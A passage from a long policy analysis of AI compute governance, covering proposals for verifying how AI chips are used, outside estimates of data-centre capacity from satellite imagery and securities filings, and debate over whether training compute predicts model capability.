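The data would be least useful for judging American companies. Most of the world's AI supercomputer performance is in the United States, including the largest known clusters, but under Huizenga's amendment the Act may not be read as applying to chips inside the country. The US government could end up with a detailed record of advanced American chips in Malaysia and none of those in Texas. To compare the leading American developers, an assessor would still need reports from the owners of large clusters, like those Executive Order 14110 once required.

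## Could hardware show what chips are used for?

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that at most the code and data differ. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because the same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

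Usage verification means confirming what kind of work chips have done, or how much. It could help someone assess who holds power by testing whether a company's declared training total is true and by showing what the rest of its chips were doing. Most published proposals come from researchers thinking about treaties between rival states. The proposals are complicated because they have to work even when the chips' owner is a government trying hard to hide something.

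### Logs on the chips

Shavit's scheme is the earliest of the main proposals. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The owner stores the copy. The chip, or a server the inspectors trust, keeps a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the data that works like a fingerprint.
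2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights at various stages.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner must supply the transcript of the run that produced those weights. Rerunning parts of the training then tests whether the transcript is genuine.
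4. Governments track new chips from the factory to their owners, so that inspectors have a complete list to choose from.

A genuine transcript would reveal far more than a notification to the European Commission does. It would establish the total training compute, the kinds of data used, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and how well the finished model does on agreed tests.

Inspectors could catch a very large training run by examining a small sample of chips. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s spends a year on a forbidden run, and the part beyond the legal limit takes 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That part would occupy about 4,000 chips, or 4 per cent of the company's total, running at full speed for the year. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, so a chip used in the run has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one after 30 days. A chip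 chosen at random therefore has about a 3.8 per cent chance of containing evidence. The chance that 60 randomly chosen chips all contain none is 0.962⁶⁰, or about 10 per cent, so inspecting 60 chips a year would give about a 90 per cent chance of catching the company.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the same company would need about 24,300 inspections a year. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could catch runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. That estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

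The scheme would require chipmakers to approve only firmware that keeps logs, owners to store transcripts, and a group of governments to monitor the factories. It also requires an efficient and provably secure way to confirm that a transcript is genuine. Nobody has found one, and researchers have defeated some earlier versions of the idea. Shavit presents the scheme as a high-level design that isolates problems for others to solve.

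The scheme would also leave some chips uncovered. AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a model. Until someone finds one, the scheme would have to let owners exempt some of their chips, and it would give assurance only about the rest. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

### A second processor beside each chip

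Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. They call the whole device a flexHEG. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside, with access to all data and instructions passing in either direction, and could sign statements about the chip's work. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including its signing key, so it could no longer sign such statements.

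A guarantee processor would have continuous access, while Shavit's inspectors would have only occasional snapshots. Processors in many enclosures could also combine their records to support a claim about a whole cluster, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, or that nobody had ever trained a model above some threshold on a particular set of devices. This would make the evidence much more complete, but only for chips inside the enclosures.

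Even a perfect device could show only what the chip computed, not why. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which might look the same whether the aim was to repair them or to exploit them. Similarly, an assessor might learn how much compute a company used to run a model without learning whether the company was serving its users or manipulating them.

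Chip companies would have to redesign their products or attach the new parts to existing ones. Rival states would trust the design only if it were open to inspection and all sides monitored the supply chain. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they think very strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years, and early versions may be less secure.

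Petrie and colleagues hope that commercial demand will pay for some of the work. Companies already want to protect their models from theft, and chipmakers have responded with confidential computing, hardware features that hide code and data even from the machine's owner and can prove which program ran. Petrie and colleagues imagine early devices that combine these features with custom network cards, locks, seals and cameras. Governments might require the devices for some exported chips and later adopt them for treaties.

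### Six layers of verification

In their 2025 framework, Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification rather than depending on any single device. A full check has to establish whether the declared work is described accurately, whether it follows the rules, whether the known data centres did any other large-scale work, and whether there are hidden data centres. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions.

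| Layer | What it could establish | What it relies on | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips ran | Chips that run only approved system software and reveal any tampering | Some features are on sale, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fit the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted, and readable traffic | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
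| Analogue sensors | Whether power use and other physical measurements fit the declared work | Sensors in data centres, and trusted chips to rerun samples of the work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Employees who are willing and able to report | Could start soonest |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation that staff give away | Access to staff, and the difficulty of lying consistently | Simple and well established |
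| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | The skill of spy agencies, not the owner's cooperation | Already exists, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The framework covers large-scale inference as well as training, so it could fill one of the biggest gaps in today's reporting laws. However, it applies only to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

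The on-chip layer would give the most detailed picture, but it relies on the chips to check themselves, and existing security features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

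Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because they are separate devices, which engineers can design for security rather than speed. Some could also be added to existing chips. But they only take measurements from outside the chip, so any estimate of what it is doing has a margin of error, which might hide a small amount of undeclared work. That would matter less to someone comparing the largest AI companies than to a treaty inspector looking for one forbidden run.

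Layers that rely on people need no new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper names 1,254. But nobody knows how reliable these layers would be, and Baker and colleagues warn that as AI takes over more engineering, fewer employees may know enough to report a violation. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues recommend against developing them because of the potential for abuse.

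### How mature is the technology?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the most systematic answer, rating 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. It rates a mechanism "currently deployable" if working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" if engineers could build it without fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is only a concept. These are the ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to usage.

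| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Sorting jobs by type from cloud measurements | Currently deployable if customers cooperate, near-term if they don't |
| Monitoring electricity use | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Confidential computing as proof of what chips did | Requires R&D |
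| Proof of training, including Shavit's scheme | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG claims | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that start only when several parties approve | Speculative |

Most of the mechanisms that are ready are the ones that reveal least about how chips are used. Ansari similarly finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. On-chip mechanisms might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Ansari also notes that none of the EU, the United States and the UK has set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures companies report.

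The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of published work, not on tests or a survey of experts. Companies or intelligence agencies may have made progress in secret.

Koopmanschap and Barten sound more optimistic. They compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification. They conclude that existing ideas would probably be enough to stop violations at known facilities, and that efforts to find hidden facilities would fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

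The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident partly because inspectors could switch off any chips they couldn't verify and, as a last resort, shut down the whole site. Shutting down a site would stop a violation without showing an assessor what the chips had been doing. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave aside legal, commercial and political obstacles.

Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK government's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests using existing confidential computing features. The pilot concerned a model's properties, not a company's total use of compute. According to Petrie and colleagues, the confidential computing available for AI chips in early 2025 didn't support work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

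Researchers are also testing sensors on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, from November 2026, uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The recordings cover training, inference and non-AI work, including training hidden within what the owner had declared as inference. That is the right kind of test for a declaration, but it used one chip, and a frontier cluster has tens of thousands or more.

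*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world instead of attaching a device to every chip. It addresses two of Baker and colleagues' four questions: whether declared work is described accurately and whether the cluster did anything else. It does not address whether the declared work follows the rules.

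Research on these hardware mechanisms has had little funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and funders expected to give another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025, which together is roughly the price of a few hundred H100s.

### Proving a fact without revealing a secret

A company might have to reveal secrets such as its training data, code and weights to prove what its chips did. All three proposals are meant to let a checker confirm a fact about these secrets without seeing them.

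Shavit would use a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that is isolated from the outside world. At first the company would hand over only hashes of its transcripts. Later it would load the real transcripts onto the cluster, which would confirm that they matched the hashes, rerun parts of the training and report whether the checks succeeded. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the checker would supply and operate such a cluster, so that it could trust the result, while the company would supervise its use and limit what information could leave. In a flexHEG, the guarantee processor would similarly sign a general claim without revealing the details behind it.

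Limiting the information that leaves the cluster protects the company's secrets but also limits what an assessor can learn. A treaty inspector may need only a yes or no, such as confirmation that a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone comparing companies would learn little from that answer, just as California's threshold reveals little about the companies above it. The hardware could in principle confirm an exact compute total, but a company might resist because rivals could learn from it.

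Some questions need a more flexible examination than a fixed test. Human auditors could follow up on surprising results, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, since operators could wipe the AI's memory afterwards, though they say it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

Records of who owns large clusters are less sensitive than records of what runs on them, because a rival can't use a list of data centres to build a model. This helps people assessing who holds power, since they often need the ownership records first.

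### Could someone use the hardware to control chips?

A device that can check what a chip is doing may also be able to stop it. Petrie and colleagues say that flexHEGs could enforce rules as well as verify claims. A guarantee processor could refuse to run work without a valid licence, or require several states to approve a large training run. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches.

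The power to disable chips remotely might belong to very few governments. Ansari warns that it would favour the states that produce chips, above all the United States, and that importing countries would resist it. A hospital or ministry whose AI system ran on such chips would depend on whoever controlled the licences. In Pettit's terms, that controller would dominate the institution if it could cut off the system at will.

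Shavit calls the logging scheme non-coercive because it works only while the chips' owner continues to take part. That is a fair description of a treaty that a state can leave, but it is less convincing for a company whose government requires it to participate.

Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose requiring several major states to approve every rule, so that no single state could use the system for its own ends. This would protect those states from one another, but it would give less protection to a small country or a company if the major states agreed among themselves.

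They also reply that flexHEGs could verify without enforcing anything. They argue that this would give governments no new power to coerce, and that determined states can already carry out extensive surveillance. This is the stronger argument, but it depends on the devices remaining verification-only. If a firmware update could add enforcement later, whoever controlled the updates would have power over the chips from the start, so a republican would want to know who could block such an update.

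Baker and colleagues are more cautious about mechanisms that both check and enforce. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and they describe a form of licensing in which the checker could see which chips were licensed but couldn't refuse a licence. Network taps and sensors may also be less threatening, since simple sensors can record a chip's activity without interfering with it. But the chips' owners would still need to make sure nobody had built in a hidden means of spying or sabotage.

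### What a domestic assessor could use

A regulator overseeing domestic companies has an easier task than a treaty inspector. It can demand documents, send inspectors and punish false statements, and it may have good reason to trust a chip's manufacturer even if it doesn't trust the owner. Ansari argues that the security needed depends on the opponent. Existing techniques could in principle deal with most companies that want to avoid reporting, while against a hostile state the realistic aim is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence.

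H100s already contain counters that record FLOP, data traffic and power use. Engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against a determined opponent, but suggests adapting them for near-term domestic regulation with cooperative cloud providers. The technique might be especially useful for monitoring companies that own their data centres, which have no cloud bills to check.

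Most of the mechanisms Ansari lists as best for domestic regulation are familiar: cloud providers' records, customer identification, sorting computing jobs by type, and licensing. The exception is confidential computing. Ansari describes the whole list as deployable now or in the near term, but in the same paper rates using confidential computing to prove what AI chips did as still requiring R&D.

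How much a regulator could verify also depends on the claim. Baker and colleagues explain that a narrow claim about how a company used its chips needs fewer checks than a claim that it did nothing else. To prove that it had trained a particular model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer wouldn't have to show that it had no hidden data centres. But someone assessing a company's power usually wants to know whether it has anything bigger, and ruling that out requires the broader claim to be verified.

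Companies could take a first step without any new law. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs and help one another check them. This would test the method and make those runs easier to verify later. It wouldn't prove that a company had trained no other models, so an assessor who suspected a company of hiding its strongest model would need other evidence.

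## How much can outsiders learn without mandatory reports?

Researchers with no power to demand records can already find many of the largest AI data centres, estimate their size and work out roughly who owns the world's AI chips. They know much less about who uses the chips and for what. Many of the best public figures come from Epoch AI, an independent non-profit founded in 2021 whose data anyone can use. Its researchers use manufacturers' sales figures to trace chips to their owners and users, and examine individual sites to estimate how many chips each one holds.

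### From sales to owners and users

Chip companies report their revenue to investors, and dividing it by an average price gives a rough number of chips sold. Finding out who bought them is harder, because buyers rarely disclose their purchases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts with Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. It then divides that half using analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21 per cent of the revenue in 2024 and Meta about 11 per cent.

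They then compare these shares with each company's capital spending. Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025 that an 11 per cent share would have meant Nvidia's chips were a shrinking part of it. That seemed unlikely during an AI boom, so they raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent. The adjustment is sensible, but the result is still an estimate. Meta did once announce a number, saying in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) that year, but it never confirmed that it had.

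Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. On this measure, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

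Those figures show how concentrated chip ownership is, but they barely cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore gives separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
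| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure comes from its own statements about its electricity capacity, which it said had tripled in a year to 1.9 gigawatts. No other leading developer has published such a series, so for the others the researchers combine financial filings, analysts' estimates and their own studies of data centres. They are least certain about Google DeepMind and Meta, because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI laboratory, cloud customers and products such as advertising. The estimates are good enough to show that OpenAI had far more compute than SpaceXAI, but not to show whether OpenAI or Google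 DeepMind had the most.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's total. Judging the leading developers by the holdings of the companies that own the chips would therefore count a lot of compute that those developers don't use.

### Estimating a site's size from its cooling

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment is a clue to how many it contains. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes the steps:

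1. Researchers find a site through news stories, company announcements, permits or satellite images.
2. They count the cooling units, measure the fans and estimate how much heat the units could remove, based on the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. They subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment. This gives the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to its computers.
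4. They divide the IT power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

American data centres usually need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the permits often state the number and power of the generators. Blueprints, substations, gas turbines and drone footage can provide further checks. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, researchers compared six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

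The cooling method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. They believe their estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. But they adjusted the model to fit some of the figures they use to judge it, so its errors at new sites may be larger. They also have to identify the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling for another and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later corrected the error.

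### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. Cottier and Bye (2026) explain the method in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

The satellite images show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two zones they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment. One image seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans have coloured "ghosts", which indicate that they are moving. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page with a timeline of the site, adds that cars were parked in front of one building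 by May 2026. The researchers concluded from signs like these that three of the four buildings were operating by 18 August.

No outsider saw the chips, so Cottier and Bye had to infer their number and type. The cooling equipment suggested that the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power. They cut this by about a quarter because racks in the wider Horinger district are reportedly 76 per cent occupied. That left 216 megawatts, of which 170 were in the three working buildings. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910Bs. Huawei's own disclosures suggest that a 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100.

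The estimate for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 1,112,000. If that figure is exact, Horinger has between 3 and 13 per cent of its capacity. The central estimate of 7 per cent is therefore uncertain, but Horinger is much smaller even at the top of the range, where Colossus 2 would be nearly eight times as large.

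Electricity data alone would have made the two sites look much closer in computing capacity. Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power, but SpaceX's Nvidia chips do about two and a half times as much work per watt. Epoch AI's *Data centers* shows the same problem within the United States, where an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less compute.

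The comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't compare the countries as a whole. Horinger may not be China's largest AI data centre, since Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison also doesn't identify who trains or runs models at Horinger, which probably serves a variety of users.

### Where companies later disclosed the figures

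The figure for Colossus 2 is firmer than the one for Horinger because SpaceX has published its chip counts. They appear in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the registration statement that companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the filing's figures: about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors in the first cluster, another 110,000 GB300s in the second, and at least 220,000 more GB300s in the next phase.

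The filing described that last phase as an expansion, so outsiders still had to find out whether SpaceX had completed it. By mid-June 2026, the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generating capacity for about 900. The AI servers in the whole complex needed at least 830 megawatts, so the researchers concluded that the expansion was finished.

Satellite imagery had also contradicted an announcement in early 2026 by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that an image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. The filing later supported the satellite evidence, since it put the first two clusters at about 430 megawatts combined, and the second was probably not ready until around April.

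Company disclosures have confirmed other outside estimates too. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's older site, Colossus 1, and gave its size as more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips. Epoch AI had estimated 340 megawatts. SpaceX then reported a company-wide total of 1.4 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. The outside estimates for the two Colossus sites total about 1.29 gigawatts, which is 8 per cent less, although SpaceX may have counted power differently.

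Securities filings can also identify a tenant. SpaceX's filing disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for compute. But these filings are meant to inform investors, and the company has some choice about what else to include. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that a draft put the cost of building the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and that SpaceX removed the figure before filing.

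So outsiders already depend on mandatory reports, though governments require them for other reasons, such as protecting investors or limiting air pollution. Outsiders can learn less where companies don't have to publish such records. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) points out that the biggest tenant of China's data centres files no annual report with American regulators. Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity, for AI and other work, differ by a factor of 15.

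### How the estimates do on the five tests

Openness is the main strength of outside estimates. Courts, journalists and rival companies can use Epoch AI's figures and examine the calculations, which they could not do with a regulator's sealed file. Some outside research is less open. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Everlyn and colleagues' work, sells its data-centre model to companies.

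The estimates are accurate enough to separate holders that differ by a factor of ten, and often by a factor of two or three, but they are far from complete. On 3 December 2026 the researchers estimated that their list of data centres covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The earlier dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* captured only 10 to 20 per cent in 2025. The missing sites include many with less than 100 megawatts, and the cooling method doesn't suit every building design. Outsiders can use total chip sales to estimate roughly how much is missing, whereas a regulator's file of training reports contains no such total. *AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, probably understates Chinese compute because it leaves out smuggled chips.

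Some figures are more current than others. The researchers update their figures for some sites within weeks, but the November estimate for Horinger relied on images from August, and the table of developers gives figures for December 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the developers' figures are probably well out of date.

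Outsiders have the most trouble identifying who uses the chips. Satellite images can't show who rents a building's chips, and the contracts are often secret. Even for the VNET site, Epoch AI says only that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. Cross-border renting is even harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers. The low end is about what SpaceXAI used in December 2025, and the high end is more than the total for all five developers in the table.

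Outsiders also struggle to find out what a developer does with its compute. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and development, including training. But even a perfect count of a developer's chips wouldn't show which models it had trained. At 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, 1.74 million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, in about 20 hours. A company with that much capacity could have trained several unreleased models above the threshold, or none.

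### What would a mandatory report add?

Mandatory reports of the location and size of large clusters would reveal little new about the biggest American sites. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have required SpaceX to tell the government that Colossus 2 existed, where it was and how powerful it was, but all of that is now public. Reports would be more useful for smaller or less visible sites, and for companies whose computing power is too similar for outsiders to rank.

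American and European reporting laws would add nothing to what outsiders know about Horinger, because neither government can readily make Huawei report on a data centre in China. Images and sales figures will probably remain the main public evidence about rival states, whatever companies have to report at home.

Reports from cloud providers would add much more, because they would link chips to the companies that use them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using American compute without customer identification or something similar. Even a count of chip-hours for the largest foreign customers would greatly improve on a range whose high end is 13 times its low end.

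Developers' own reports would add most if they covered inference and internal models. The EU's notifications give a compute figure for a single model, sometimes before the model exists. Satellite images can't provide that figure. But the notifications don't show how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers.

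## Does the most compute mean the most capability?

Even a perfect record of who uses the most compute wouldn't show who has the strongest models. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, produced xAI's Grok 4, which isn't the most capable model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. OpenAI and Anthropic rarely disclose training compute, so they may have used more than xAI did. Even so, an assessor who relied on known training runs would wrongly conclude that xAI had the most capable model.

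### Why compute predicts performance

The best argument for using compute as a proxy for capability comes from scaling laws. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a well-known version:

L = E + A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. P and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the formula for training compute, C ≈ 6 × P × D. E is the error that remains however large the model and its dataset become. A, B, α and β are constants found by experiment. A developer with more compute can increase both P and D, which lowers the loss, but by less with each further increase.

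Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs have clearly lower loss. But low loss isn't the same as useful skill, and they report that compute correlates only weakly with results averaged over many tasks and doesn't reliably predict results on any one task. Skills can also appear abruptly. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because tests mark answers as right or wrong, with no partial credit.

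Epoch AI tested how closely benchmark scores track training compute by using the scores to estimate the compute of models whose true figures it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so the method wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. Benchmark scores can therefore separate models whose compute differs tenfold, but not twofold. Epoch AI didn't apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may depend on training compute differently.

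### Why a smaller training run can produce a better model

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, compares three estimates of how quickly the compute needed halves, which range from six to eight months. If it halves every seven and a half months, it falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023, when President Biden's executive order set that threshold, would need about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

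Reinforcement learning and other post-training have further weakened the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and its release seemed to strengthen doubts within AI companies about the value of ever larger training runs.

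Compute in the final training run, which is what most laws cover, fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 while capability rose. This doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering to OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

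Training compute totals don't include inference compute. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the top score on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. These figures don't separate the effect of thinking for longer, which uses more inference compute, from the effect of the reinforcement learning that taught the models to do it.

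An assessor could count inference chips as well, but FLOP/s is a poor measure of what those chips can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The number of agents a chip can run also depends on the speed of its memory and its links to other chips.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from someone else's training run. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) lists it among several ways to make a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026. Training on well-chosen synthetic data can have similar effects. In one experiment described by Erben and colleagues, it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter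 model's score on a mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent while adding only about 2 per cent to its training compute. They caution that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects.

A company can also skip training and download a model whose weights are public. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. A register of training runs would not list a company that ran such a model on a huge scale, so a record of its chips or cloud bills would be more useful.

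### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), before most of this evidence existed. Erben and colleagues discuss many of the same objections in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and concede much of the criticism.

Hooker's first objection is that larger models aren't reliably better. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released the year before and has more than 20 times as many parameters. Erben and colleagues accept that a given amount of compute produces more capable models over time. But they argue that developers have tended to use the compute this saves for even larger runs, so the largest runs at any time should still produce the frontier models. GPT-5 was an exception to this tendency, although Epoch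 AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with its next flagship model.

Hooker also notes that developers can improve a model greatly after pre-training, or by letting it use more compute at inference. Erben and colleagues agree that this has weakened the link between training compute and capability. They would count the compute used in any later training that updates the model, and they argue that such techniques need a well pre-trained model to build on. But the research they cite suggests that reasoning across many subjects starts to improve markedly at around 1.6 billion parameters. If that is the minimum size, the requirement would exclude very few companies.

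Hooker also objects that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so no particular number of FLOP marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. Erben and colleagues don't dispute this, and say that the relationship between capability and risk is poorly understood and changes as society adapts. They think the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the EU's AI Act also allows the Commission to put a model below it in the top category.

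Hooker complains that training compute is hard to define and measure. Erben and colleagues respond with detailed counting rules, some of which the Commission adopted. Hooker also objects to writing a fixed number into law, and recommends thresholds that adjust to the models being released, alongside other measures of risk. Erben and colleagues want the threshold reviewed twice a year and suggest tying it to the largest known training runs.

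The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give compute. Erben and colleagues keep it as the first filter because they know of no better measure available before a model is released. That is a good reason for a safety regulator, but it is less persuasive for someone assessing power, who can usually wait and test a model once it is on sale. If a company keeps a model to itself, outsiders can't test it, and compute may be the best evidence they can get.

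### Can compute pick out the top 10 to 20 models?

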